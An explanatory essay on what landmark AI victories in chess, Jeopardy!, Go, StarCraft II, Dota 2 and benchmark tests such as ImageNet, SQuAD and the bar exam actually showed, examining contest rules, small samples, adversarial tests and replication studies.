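# What happened after landmark AI victories, and what it shows about claims of general ability

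## Landmark victories and the argument built on them

A landmark victory in artificial intelligence (AI) is a public result in which an AI system matches or beats top humans, or solves a famous problem, and which many people take as a sign of broader ability. The last condition matters because programs often overtake people at obscure tasks without anyone concluding much from it. When a program beats a world champion, people want to know what else it can do, or what the next one will do. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, recalls that after the Go program AlphaGo won its matches, audiences everywhere asked AI researchers whether computers had finally become intelligent. People now ask much the same about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

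### The victories

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ over six games in New York. It was the first machine to beat a chess champion in a traditional match, according to Weber (1997) in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*. IBM's next celebrated winner was Watson, a question-answering computer that appeared on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Watson finished with $77,147, while its opponents, the former champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, had $24,000 and $21,600, according to Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson*.

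In 2015, programs that label photographs passed an estimate of human accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories of object. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, called Lee the best player of the past decade in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). Experts had thought such a win was at least ten years away.

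In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at the team video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy video game StarCraft II. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins so well that Hassabis and Manyika consider a fifty-year-old grand challenge solved. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous mathematics problems that no human had solved.

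### What the makers said

IBM denied that Deep Blue was intelligent but still promised a great deal from it. McCarty (1997), in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, copied IBM's page of questions and answers to a mailing list for humanities scholars on the day before the final game. IBM wrote that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence and was less intelligent than the stupidest person. But it also wrote that a system that speeds up solutions by powers of ten would "make a difference far beyond the chessboard". IBM described chess as a version "in miniature" of the problem facing an airline with 570 planes of 25 types and 150 destinations, where the gap between a pretty good schedule and the best one runs to billions.

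After the match, IBM named more uses for Deep Blue's technology. In The Christian Science Monitor's *After Chess Romp, Deep Blue's Makers Mull Their Next Move*, team leader Chung-Jen Tan said that IBM had mainly wanted to demonstrate parallel processing, the coordination of many computers on a single problem, and that the same process would work for financial modelling. Firstpost's *The 1997 chess game that thrust AI into the spotlight* reports that he also mentioned weather forecasting. India Environment Portal's *Deeper Blue's next move* reports that IBM expected that within two years scientists would have the computing speed to model new drugs and test their effects. Mark Bregman, who ran the IBM division behind the underlying computer, made the broadest claim. Dataquest's *Algorithms and parallel processing Daring To Think Deep* quotes him as saying that this time "the winner will be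 everyone whose life is touched by information technology".

IBM had applications for Watson in mind before the contest. It wanted a challenge that would rival Deep Blue's popular appeal and also bear on its business, according to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010). Its authors named health care, customer support and legal compliance among the areas where question-answering technology could help professionals make decisions, but warned that the quiz did not cover every aspect of question answering. On 17 February 2011, the day after the final episode, IBM (2011) announced an agreement with Nuance, a speech-recognition company, to take Watson into medicine, with the first products due in 18 to 24 months. IBM said a doctor considering a diagnosis would use Watson to go through reference works, earlier cases and the latest journals, which could help the doctor "confidently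 determine the most likely diagnosis and treatment options".

In January 2016, before the match with Lee, Hassabis (2016) announced in *AlphaGo* that DeepMind's program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none behind closed doors the previous October. He considered it most important that AlphaGo had used general machine-learning techniques to work out how to win, rather than hand-written rules, and he hoped that such techniques would one day help with problems "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis". Google repeated the hope after the match, in a post that a blog later reprinted as *What we learned in Seoul with AlphaGo* (2017), but added that a machine that could learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still "a long way" off. Ten years later, Hassabis (2026) takes a firmer tone in *From games to biology and beyond*, writing that AlphaGo signalled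 that the techniques for real scientific problems had arrived.

### The argument in four steps

Between a victory and a promise of this kind lies some reasoning that press releases rarely spell out. Written down, it goes like this:

1. The system beat the best humans under the contest's rules.
2. So it is better than humans at the task, also under other rules, on other inputs and against other opponents.
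3. A person who could do this could do related tasks. So the system can do them too, or a system built the same way can.
4. So it will bring benefits when people put it to work.

The first step is a matter of record. (For an open problem in mathematics there is no human opponent to beat, and the record is a correct proof.)

People often take the second step, from a particular result to a broader claim, without noticing. IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, billed the 1997 match as "the world's best chess player vs. Garry Kasparov", a line that opens the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). This billing ranked the computer above every other player, though Kasparov was its only opponent in the match. Ferrucci (2013), who led the Watson project, remembers similar headlines about a computer outperforming human experts at answering a broad range of questions in ordinary language. The contest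 was a game of *Jeopardy!* against two people. For a mathematical result, the second step would be to claim that the system does as well on problems that somebody else picks.

The third step draws on experience with people. Playing Go well takes a person years of training and, as Plaat writes, considerable intelligence, so people naturally expect a strong Go player to be good at other tasks that require planning. AI developers choose their contests partly for this reason. Ferrucci and colleagues describe the question behind both Deep Blue and Watson as whether a computer can compete with the best humans at "a task thought to require high levels of human intelligence".

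Some people rejected this step before Deep Blue's match with Kasparov was over. McCarty's posting also includes a comment by the philosopher John Searle, who held that a machine that beats people at chess is no more important than a pocket calculator that adds better than they do. The forecaster Paul Saffo called chess a constrained formal problem and thought that beating a grandmaster made computers no smarter than they had been the day before. In 2016, Hassabis gave a defense of the step that does not depend on machines being like people. He argued that the method that produced the winner is general, so it should produce winners elsewhere.

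The fourth step involves factors that no contest measures, such as cost and whether the intended users actually use the system. A diagnostic program could be right every time and still help nobody if it only gave doctors information they already had.

Each numbered step in the argument depends only partly on the one before it. A hidden weakness in the winning system at its own task counts against the claim that the same system will do related tasks. The weakness matters less to a claim about other systems built the same way, because a program can lose to a trick at Go while its training method works well on proteins.

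### Robustness, breadth and transfer

Robustness means keeping performance when inputs, opponents or conditions change, including when someone chooses them to cause failure. Breadth is the range of different tasks that a single system does well. A pocket calculator is robust but narrow, because it multiplies correctly whatever numbers a hostile user types in but can only do arithmetic. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes programs and plans meals has breadth, but it is not robust if slightly rewording a request spoils its programs. The second step of the argument is a claim about robustness, and the third, when people make it about the winning system, is a claim about breadth.

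Average-case performance is how well a system does on the opponents or inputs it ordinarily meets, while worst-case performance is how well it does when someone chooses the opponent or input to make it fail. The two can differ greatly even in a simple game. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock will win, lose and draw a third of the rounds each against people who choose at random, and no strategy would do better against them. But the same player will lose every round to an opponent who has noticed the habit.

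Exploitability measures how much a best possible opponent gains against a fixed strategy, compared with the game's value under perfect play. Perfect play in rock-paper-scissors is a random choice with equal odds. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the game is then worth 0 to each side. The best reply to constant rock gains 1 per round, so constant rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, which has about 10^172 possible states. Researchers can instead train an opponent to beat a particular program, and the opponent's gains give a lower bound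 on the program's exploitability.

"Superhuman", then, needs its conditions attached. It means better than the best humans at a stated task, under stated rules and against stated opponents.

There are also two ways to apply the work behind a victory to a new field. In system transfer, people use the winning system itself for a new task. For example, the slides for Ferrucci's talk *Building Watson* (2010) describe how his team ran the *Jeopardy!* system, unchanged, on 188 diagnosis questions from a quiz for doctors. In method transfer, people build a new system for the new task using the winner's training method or design. DeepMind (2016) applied what it called "AlphaGo-like techniques" to cooling Google's data centres, which did not require a system that could play Go, and reported a 15% improvement in the buildings' energy efficiency.

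The makers promised different kinds of transfer. For Watson, IBM offered the system itself with medical expertise added, while DeepMind offered a training method. Deep Blue's case was closer to DeepMind's, since IBM wanted to sell the parallel computer that Deep Blue ran on. Bartholomew, Greengard and colleagues noted that similar machines were already in use at more than 2,800 sites; the chess algorithms and custom chips were added for the match.

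### How a program such as AlphaGo works

Programs for chess and Go look ahead. Each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply to another, so the possibilities branch like a tree. Tree search explores part of this tree before the program moves. In the classic design, which Plaat traces back to Alan Turing, a search function looks ahead and an evaluation function scores each position it reaches. Deep Blue could examine up to 50 billion positions in the three minutes available for a move, according to Bartholomew and colleagues. In *Deep Blue*, its designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list a special chess chip and a complex evaluation function among the reasons it won.

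Go has too many positions for this, and it is very hard to write down what makes a Go position good. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, therefore gave AlphaGo two neural networks, which are large formulas that a computer tunes on examples. The policy network proposes likely moves, which reduces the breadth of the search because the program can skip moves that look hopeless. The value network estimates who will win from a position, which reduces the depth of the search because the program need not play every line out to the end.

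DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate human experts, using 30 million moves from their games, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. AlphaGo's networks then played thousands of games against copies of themselves, a method called self-play, and the training procedure adjusted them by trial and error to favour moves that had led to wins. Later programs learned without human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used one method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

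KataGo, a free Go program, belongs to the same family, and Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out how it works. Its search consists of many short trips down the tree. A trip starts at the current position and picks one move after another until it reaches a position that is not in the tree yet. The program adds this position, and the networks' estimate for it feeds into the averages of all the moves that led there. At each fork the program takes the move with the highest value of

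V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average result that the program has predicted for the move so far, P is the policy network's initial weight for it, n is the number of trips that have already gone through it, and N is the total for all the moves at that fork. Say there are two candidate moves and 100 trips so far. The first has V = 0.55, P = 0.7 and n = 84, which comes to about 0.64. The second has V = 0.50, P = 0.3 and n = 16, and comes to about 0.69. So the next trip goes to the second move, although it looks worse on average, because the program has examined it so little. As the trips add up, most of them go to the moves that hold up.

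The search is also used in training. After each batch of self-play games, the training procedure adjusts the policy network towards the moves the search favoured and the value network towards the actual winners. Better networks improve the search, which then gives the networks better moves to learn from. To keep this loop from settling too early on familiar moves, KataGo mixes random noise into the policy network's weights at the start of a search. Wu's main run began with random play and surpassed a leading earlier program, Facebook's ELF OpenGo, after 19 days and about 4.2 million games.

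A Go program's search effort is measured in visits (Wu calls them "playouts"), the number of positions it examines before each move. With one visit, the program does not search and relies on its policy network alone. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest KataGo network at the time of their experiments played like a weak professional without search and at a superhuman level beyond 128 visits. They estimated that with 512 visits its Elo rating was more than 600 points above the best human's. A 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. They based these estimates on linked results between programs, assuming that a program that beats another will also beat whatever the other one beats.

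## What a contest shows: rules, opponents and sample size

A program that is superhuman under one set of rules, or against one set of opponents, may not be superhuman under other rules or against other opponents. Its performance also depends on its settings, such as the number of search visits KataGo uses per move. Headlines tend to name the program and the loser but leave out the rules.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

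In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul. He started every game two stones ahead. A typical headline, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, does not mention this handicap. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) began its headline, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, with the words "Given two stones".

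In a two-stone game, the weaker player takes Black and has two stones on the board before White moves. White also gives up most of the 7.5 or so points it usually gets for moving second; KataGo got half a point. (A point is roughly one intersection of the board that a player controls.) Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed in Lantz's *Go Lives*, values this head start at 18 to 18.5 points. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), puts it at about 17. Either figure is large, because professionals often win by only a few points.

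The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game plus overtime of 30 seconds, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and, according to 羊城晚报, could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

Even so, few people in the Go world expected him to win. 观察者网, citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reported that insiders would have counted a single win as a success. Their low expectations were reasonable given Morse's estimate that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals, though those games are casual and played at a minute a move.

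Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, according to the Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. KataGo had opened with a strange-looking move. Morse recounts that Shin took it for an attempt to exploit him, played too defensively, then overcorrected and started a fight in the centre, which he lost.

For the second game, on 19 July, Shin changed his approach and chose an opening sequence long enough to fill a whole corner, which left KataGo less of the board in which to catch up. Such sequences are hard to play without preparation, but Shin had memorised the answers, partly from studying KataGo itself. The program had no information that its opponent might know them. In the middle of the game KataGo attacked and Shin thought for a while that he was losing, but he held on to win by 4.5 points. The deciding game, on 21 July, had no big fight. Shin attacked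 once, at move 80, used the attack to gain territory and won by 11.5 points.

Avoiding fights makes sense for a player with a large lead, because every complication is a chance to lose it. It makes even more sense against a program, because when KataGo starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, as 羊城晚报 explains, a human opponent has to assume that it has already found an answer. KataGo's settings may also have helped its human opponent. Its handicap mode was trained by having a copy with a deep search play a copy with a shallow one, so that the stronger copy learned aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would probably misjudge. Morse believes that the organisers had turned some of these features down. Without them, a Go program that is behind mostly looks for the best moves against an opponent as good as itself, and those moves seldom set traps.

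An unsigned analysis, Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, estimates the gap between the best human and the program by subtracting Shin's winning margins from his head start. By this measure he lost more than 18 points to KataGo in the first game, 13.5 in the second and about 7 in the third. Seven points is what Black would gain from moving first if White got almost no compensation, so the third game seems to imply that Shin could nearly hold his own without the extra stone. Morse does the same calculation and does not believe the result. The result is unreliable because the margins do not transfer to a game with a different handicap. A player who is safely ahead gives up points to keep the position simple, which makes the gap look too large. More importantly, a player without a lead cannot avoid every fight, and Shin's one big loss came from a fight, so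 the margins can also make the gap look too small.

The match does support the narrower conclusion that the best human can beat KataGo with two stones, five hours and an opponent limited to 20 seconds. On these terms the two are at least in the same range. The match gives no reason to doubt that KataGo would win an even game, and Live in the Future quotes Shin as calling a win on even terms impossible for now. When Shin lost to the Korean program HanDol in January 2019, at 18, Aju News quoted him on the "big difference in judgment". Morse also sees the difference as one of judgment. He rates Shin's move-by-move calculation in the 2026 match above KataGo's, but thinks the program is far better at telling which of two good positions is better.

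How much each condition contributed is harder to say. Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes Lee Sedol as saying that, in games since he retired, he lost to AI even with two handicap stones, and "barely" won when it had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time. That suggests the clock matters a good deal, though it is one man's recollection. The program is still strong under that limit, since on a modern graphics card KataGo can examine thousands of positions in 20 seconds, far more than the 128 visits at which Wang and colleagues say its play becomes superhuman. Morse says that the sponsors want to repeat the match every year and may next let KataGo think on Shin's time and use its handicap mode. If they change one condition at a time, the results should show how much each one matters.

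The phrase "first human" also needs a qualifier. The Korean journalist 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and notes that he received a two-stone handicap. Hardly anyone had tried before. According to Morse, top players had often played strong programs online, but never in a serious match for serious money. An amateur had already beaten KataGo without a handicap, using a trick that Wang and colleagues found by computer.

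### Rules that favoured the machine

In the earlier landmark contests the conditions often leaned the other way.

On *Jeopardy!*, contestants may not buzz until the host has finished reading the clue and a light comes on. Anyone who presses too early is locked out for a fraction of a second, so good human players listen to the host's voice and try to time their press to the light. Watson received the clue as text when the others saw it, worked on it while the host read aloud, and got an electronic signal when the buzzers opened. If its confidence in an answer was high enough, a mechanical thumb pressed the button within about a hundredth of a second. Human reactions take about a fifth of a second, so Jennings and Rutter could only beat Watson to the buzzer on those clues by anticipating the light almost perfectly. Jennings wrote afterwards that when strong players meet, the player who is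 fastest on the buzzer wins more often than the fastest thinker.

The final scores mix two abilities, knowing the answer and pressing the buzzer first. Watson could not have won on speed without knowing answers, and it was right most of the time when it buzzed. But when all three players knew the answer, the money went to the quickest. A written quiz with the same clues would have measured knowledge alone. IBM and the producers had also narrowed the task beforehand: according to Ferrucci and colleagues, they left out clues with pictures or sound and clues that need special instructions from the host.

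AlphaStar first appeared in public in January 2019, when DeepMind showed recordings of it winning all ten of its StarCraft II games against two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. Human players command an army in real time and see the battlefield through a camera that covers a small part of the map, so they constantly have to choose where to look. AlphaStar didn't have to choose, because it received information about everything its units could see, anywhere on the map, at once.

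DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar made fewer actions per minute on average than the professionals. But in battles its rate could rise above a thousand a minute, and every action was precise, while many of a human's clicks are repeats or habit. Both sides also played Protoss, one of the game's three races, on a single map, though Wünsch normally played a different race.

During the presentation Komincz played one more game, live, against a new version that had to move a camera, and he won. The wide view may have contributed to the system's ten earlier wins, though many viewers concluded that it was the main reason for them. The new version had trained for only seven days, and in DeepMind's internal tests it was nearly as strong as the version without a camera. One game cannot show whether it lost because of the camera, the shorter training or bad luck.

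The restriction in OpenAI Five's case concerned the task itself. In Dota 2, two teams of five each pick their characters from a pool of more than a hundred heroes. The heroes' abilities combine in different ways, and much of professional skill is choosing a combination that the other team cannot counter. When OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019, both sides had to pick from the same 17 heroes. The rules also excluded certain items and abilities that let a player control additional units. OG had spent years learning a larger game than the one the program trained on.

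These rules were the same for both teams, which is why the contest looked fair. A restriction can apply equally to both sides and still favour one, if only one side has prepared for nothing else. What OpenAI Five demonstrated was superhuman play at a 17-hero version of Dota 2, against one team, on one day. (Similar questions about which humans to compare with, and under what conditions, arise for written and image tests.)

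### What a few games can prove

Suppose that AlphaGo had the same chance of winning each game against Lee Sedol. It won four out of five, so the best single estimate of that chance is 80%. But a program with a much lower chance, or a higher one, could also have won four out of five. A 95% confidence interval contains the win rates that the result does not rule out, as determined by the following test.

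For the lower end, find the win rate p at which four or more wins in five games would be a 2.5% fluke:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

The solution is p ≈ 0.28. For the upper end, find the rate at which four wins or fewer would be equally surprising:

1 − p⁵ = 0.025

The interval runs from about 28% to 99.5%, so five games alone are too few to rule out that Lee was the better player.

When the program wins every game the sum is easier, because the lower end is simply the rate p at which pⁿ = 0.025 for n games. Around New Year 2017 an improved AlphaGo won 60 out of 60 online games against professionals, which puts the lower end at about 94%. Here are the same calculations for several contests:

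| Contest | Program's wins | 95% interval for its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99.5% |
| AlphaGo online, 2016–17 | 60 of 60 | 94% to 100% |
| AlphaGo against Ke Jie, 2017 | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| AlphaStar, recorded games | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| AlphaStar with camera, live game | 0 of 1 | 0% to 97.5% |
| OpenAI Five against OG, 2019 | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
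| KataGo against Shin, two stones, 2026 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |

A program needs six straight wins before the 95% confidence interval for its win rate excludes an even match. It needs about 370 straight wins to show that it wins at least 99% of the time, far more games than the contests that made the news included.

Shin's result is just as uncertain. If his chance in each game had been only 10%, the rate Morse gives for professionals against FineArt, he would still have won at least two out of three about 3% of the time. This suggests that his chances under the match rules were better than 10%, but three games are too few to show whether they were 20% or 80%.

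There is a fair objection to treating the games as if they were all anyone knew. Before the match with Lee, AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, as Silver and colleagues report, and its developers could check its progress against earlier versions every day. With this background, a 4–1 win was much better evidence than five games between strangers. The background has its own weakness, though, because beating programs shows how a system does against programs. The formal 5–0 win over Fan Hui also looks less crushing next to the informal games that the two played at a faster pace, of which AlphaGo lost two out of five. (The samples are too small to say that the faster clock made the difference.)

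More games narrow the interval around a program's win rate, but only for the conditions in which the games were played. The calculation assumes that the program, the rules, the kind of opponent and the chance of winning stay the same from game to game. The 60 online games were fast games of ordinary Go against professionals who had little time to study AlphaGo. Sixty thousand more would establish its win rate against such players to within a fraction of a percent, but not its win rate against someone who had spent months looking for a flaw.

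The calculation fails when opponents learn. A human who finds a winning plan can use it again, so the games are no longer independent, and the win rate can fall from near 100% to near zero without any change in the program. AlphaStar's opponents had little opportunity to do this in its ten recorded games because DeepMind used a different version of the program each time. KataGo already had an excellent record against ordinary opponents when researchers trained a program to beat it. *Champion Model Is No Go* reports that even a middling human player could counter that program's moves. A confidence interval based on KataGo's earlier games would not have included its win rate against that program.

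### Did later systems win without the restrictions?

The usual reply to complaints about the rules is that once developers remove a condition that helped the machine, the next machine wins anyway. For chess and Go this is right. Kasparov had complained that he could not study Deep Blue's recent games, and IBM's team could adjust the program between rounds. In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik received a copy of the program Deep Fritz to practise against before their match, and lost 4–2. In Go there was little to remove, because AlphaGo had played Lee on even terms under standard rules. A year later it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. By 2026 the organisers of a match had to give the best human a two-stone advantage and most of the thinking time to make it competitive.

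For StarCraft II, the reply is mostly right. The October 2019 version of AlphaStar used a camera, had a limit on its actions that a professional player had approved, and played all three races on the maps then in use. It reached the top league on the public server, above 99.8% of ranked players, which answers the objection about the camera. The result was still weaker than the January headlines suggested, because the top league has hundreds of members and AlphaStar never beat the reigning champion in a formal match.

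The reply fails for Dota 2. OpenAI lifted several restrictions between its first team matches in 2018 and the win over OG, but the hero pool stayed small. The company tried training with up to 25 heroes and reported that the program was still improving, though too slowly to reach professional level in time. It then retired the project. In the public games after the win, where some human teams found weaknesses, both sides still chose from the same 17 heroes. Nobody knows how OpenAI Five would have done at the full game, though the developers reasonably guessed that more training would have been enough.

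Watson never played a *Jeopardy!* rematch with a slower buzzer, so its margin without the buzzer advantage is also unknown. That mattered a great deal in 2011, when hospitals had to decide what they could infer from the victory about the system IBM was offering. It hardly matters now to the question of whether machines can answer quiz clues, since language models do so routinely.

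## Human-level test scores on new and altered questions

A written test avoids some of the problems of a match. It can have thousands of questions, so luck plays little part in the score, and every system gets the same ones. When a program scores as high as people do, headline writers tend to credit it with the skill the test is named after, such as reading or recognising objects. But the questions are only a sample, and the score is mainly useful as an estimate of how the program would do on other questions of the same kind.

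With 10,000 questions, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way. Like the intervals for win rates, though, this margin only allows for luck, and a high score can still fail to carry over in three ways:

- **The later questions differ slightly from the training material.** A program that learned what mugs look like from photographs of mugs on desks may miss a mug in a sink.
- **The program uses a cue that happens to work on this test.** If most paragraphs in a reading test mention only one year, a program can answer any question starting with "In what year" by copying that year and ignoring the rest of the question. This stops working when somebody adds a second year.
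- **The questions were in the training data.** Researchers call this test contamination. A program that has seen a problem about a train covering 240 kilometres in three hours may answer "80" from memory, and will still answer "80" if someone changes the distance to 270.

Researchers can check for these problems by collecting new questions the same way as the old ones, altering questions so that the cue or remembered answer is wrong, or using questions written after the program's training ended.

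### Image recognition

The ImageNet test asks a program to name the object in a photograph. In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that their system failed to name the object within five guesses for 4.94% of the test images. The human error rate was 5.1%, and as far as the researchers knew, this was the first published result to beat it on this test.

The human error rate of 5.1% came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that this labeller practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute. A second labeller, who had practised on only 100, got 12% of 258 images wrong, often because the right category hadn't come to mind. The difference between the program's 4.94% and the first labeller's 5.1% is two or three images in 1,500, while chance alone could shift the labeller's error rate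 by about a percentage point. So the result showed that the program was about as good as one well-practised person. The Microsoft team wrote that the result did not mean that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

Four years later, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the scores carried over to new photographs. They collected pictures from the same period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site they took to be the original source, gave crowd workers the original instructions and put together a new set of 10,000 images. With a single guess per image, the best program correctly named 82.9% of the old images and 72.2% of the new ones. Every program they tested lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 percentage points.

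An obvious suspicion was that developers had spent years tuning their programs to the old test images. In that case the newest programs, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the programs, the results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Because the slope is greater than 1, each point gained on the old images corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. AlexNet, a celebrated program from 2012, trailed the best program by 26.4 points on the old set and 28.2 on the new one. The ranking barely changed. The top program fell to third place and the fourth rose to first, while AlexNet stayed in 64th. The progress of those years was therefore real. Someone who used the old scores to choose a program would have chosen well but overestimated its accuracy on new photographs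 by more than ten points.

Part of the drop came from how Recht and colleagues built the new set. They tried to match the difficulty of the old images by using the share of crowd workers who agreed with each label, but with about ten workers per image, this share is a rough measurement. In a large pool of doubtful pictures, some score well by chance, so the new set ended up with harder pictures than intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, asked 40 workers about each image and found average agreement of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. They estimated that correcting for this leaves only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

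That does not settle the matter, because trained people did not find the new pictures harder. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five people practice for weeks and then label 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in random order. Many pictures show several objects, so the researchers accepted any label that correctly named one of them. Each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than a percentage point, while the programs, graded in the same way, lost 5 to 8 points. Three of the five people had helped check the labels months earlier and might have remembered some images, but the other two had never seen them and did just as well.

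The experiment also undercuts the 2015 claim. The five people scored 3 to 9 points higher than the programs of early 2015, and programs did not match the best of them until 2020. People lost most of their points on animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% on both sets, while the best program scored 95% on the old images and 89% on the new ones.

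Some of the mistakes were in the test's labels. One picture of a wedding party, for example, is labelled "picket fence". *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected better labels for the old images and found that the gains of recent programs were substantially smaller than when measured with the original labels. This is compatible with what Recht and colleagues found, because they had repeated the original labelling procedure, and a program that had learned the procedure's quirks would have kept its advantage on their new set.

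In the most thorough relabelling so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Correcting the labels barely changed the 91.3% score of EVA-02, a program trained for this test, but raised the score of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 from 72.5% to 77.6%. On single-category images where the original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. This suggests that some of EVA-02's lead comes from having learned the test's mistakes, though most of the lead remains after the correction.

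### Reading comprehension

In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), each question comes with a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the answer is a phrase in that paragraph. The usual score, called F1, measures how much the words in the program's answer overlap with those in the right answer, out of 100. By mid-2017 the best system scored 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba narrowly beat the human score on a stricter measure that counts only exact matches, and news outlets announced that computers could now read better than people.

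There was already good reason to doubt this. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. One of their paragraphs is about Nikola Tesla's move to Prague, and the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880. In the added sentence, someone called Tadakatsu moves to Chicago in 1881. That sentence is irrelevant to the question but resembles it more closely than the sentence with the answer does.

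Their software produced such sentences by replacing key words in the question with similar or opposite ones, making up an answer of the right type, and combining the altered question and made-up answer into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. Up to five sentences remained for each question, and the researchers scored each system on the one that led to its worst answer. The average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

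People's scores also fell under this procedure, from 92.6 to 79.5. But taking the worst of several attempts lowers anyone's score, because people sometimes make mistakes even without a trick. The fairer comparison uses one added sentence chosen at random, which lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the sixteen systems' scores by an average of about 29. In a harsher version, a search procedure picked ten words to add, whether or not they made sense, and the average for four systems fell to 6.7.

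*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examines why the trick worked, using 100 of these examples and a later, stronger system. The added sentences fooled the system when they changed a word from the question that it gave little or no weight. Ignoring such a word probably reduced accuracy very little on ordinary paragraphs, since they usually contained only one plausible answer.

### Translation and the bar exam

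Microsoft announced in March 2018 that its software had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. It meant that bilingual raters' scores for the software's translations did not differ significantly from their scores for human ones. The raters judged one sentence at a time.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators as judges. When the judges saw single sentences, they preferred the machine's version for accuracy 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human version by 52% to 37%. Software that translates each sentence separately may translate a company's name differently from one sentence to the next, which a judge who sees only one sentence can't notice. The judges preferred the human translations for fluency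 in both settings.

Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that half of the Chinese test sentences had originally been English, and translated text tends to be simpler than text originally written in Chinese. Human translations were better than those of Microsoft's system on the sentences that were originally Chinese. Microsoft's claim roughly held up under its stated conditions, but those conditions were easier than translating a Chinese newspaper for someone who will read the whole article.

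The dispute over GPT-4's score on the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, was about which test takers to compare it with. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it said that GPT-4 had passed a simulated exam with a score of 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez pointed out in 2024 that a percentile near 90 matches data from February sittings, which include many people who failed the previous July and tend to do worse. Compared with July test takers, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. He estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers and about the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it was around the 15th percentile among those who passed.

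None of this changed GPT-4's answers. A score of 298 was enough to pass in every state that used the exam, although Martínez also questioned how the essays had been graded. What the re-estimate removed was the impression that GPT-4 did better than nine out of ten future lawyers. (How exam scores relate to results in practice is a separate question, which comes up later with medical tests and patients.)

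### Altered tests for current models

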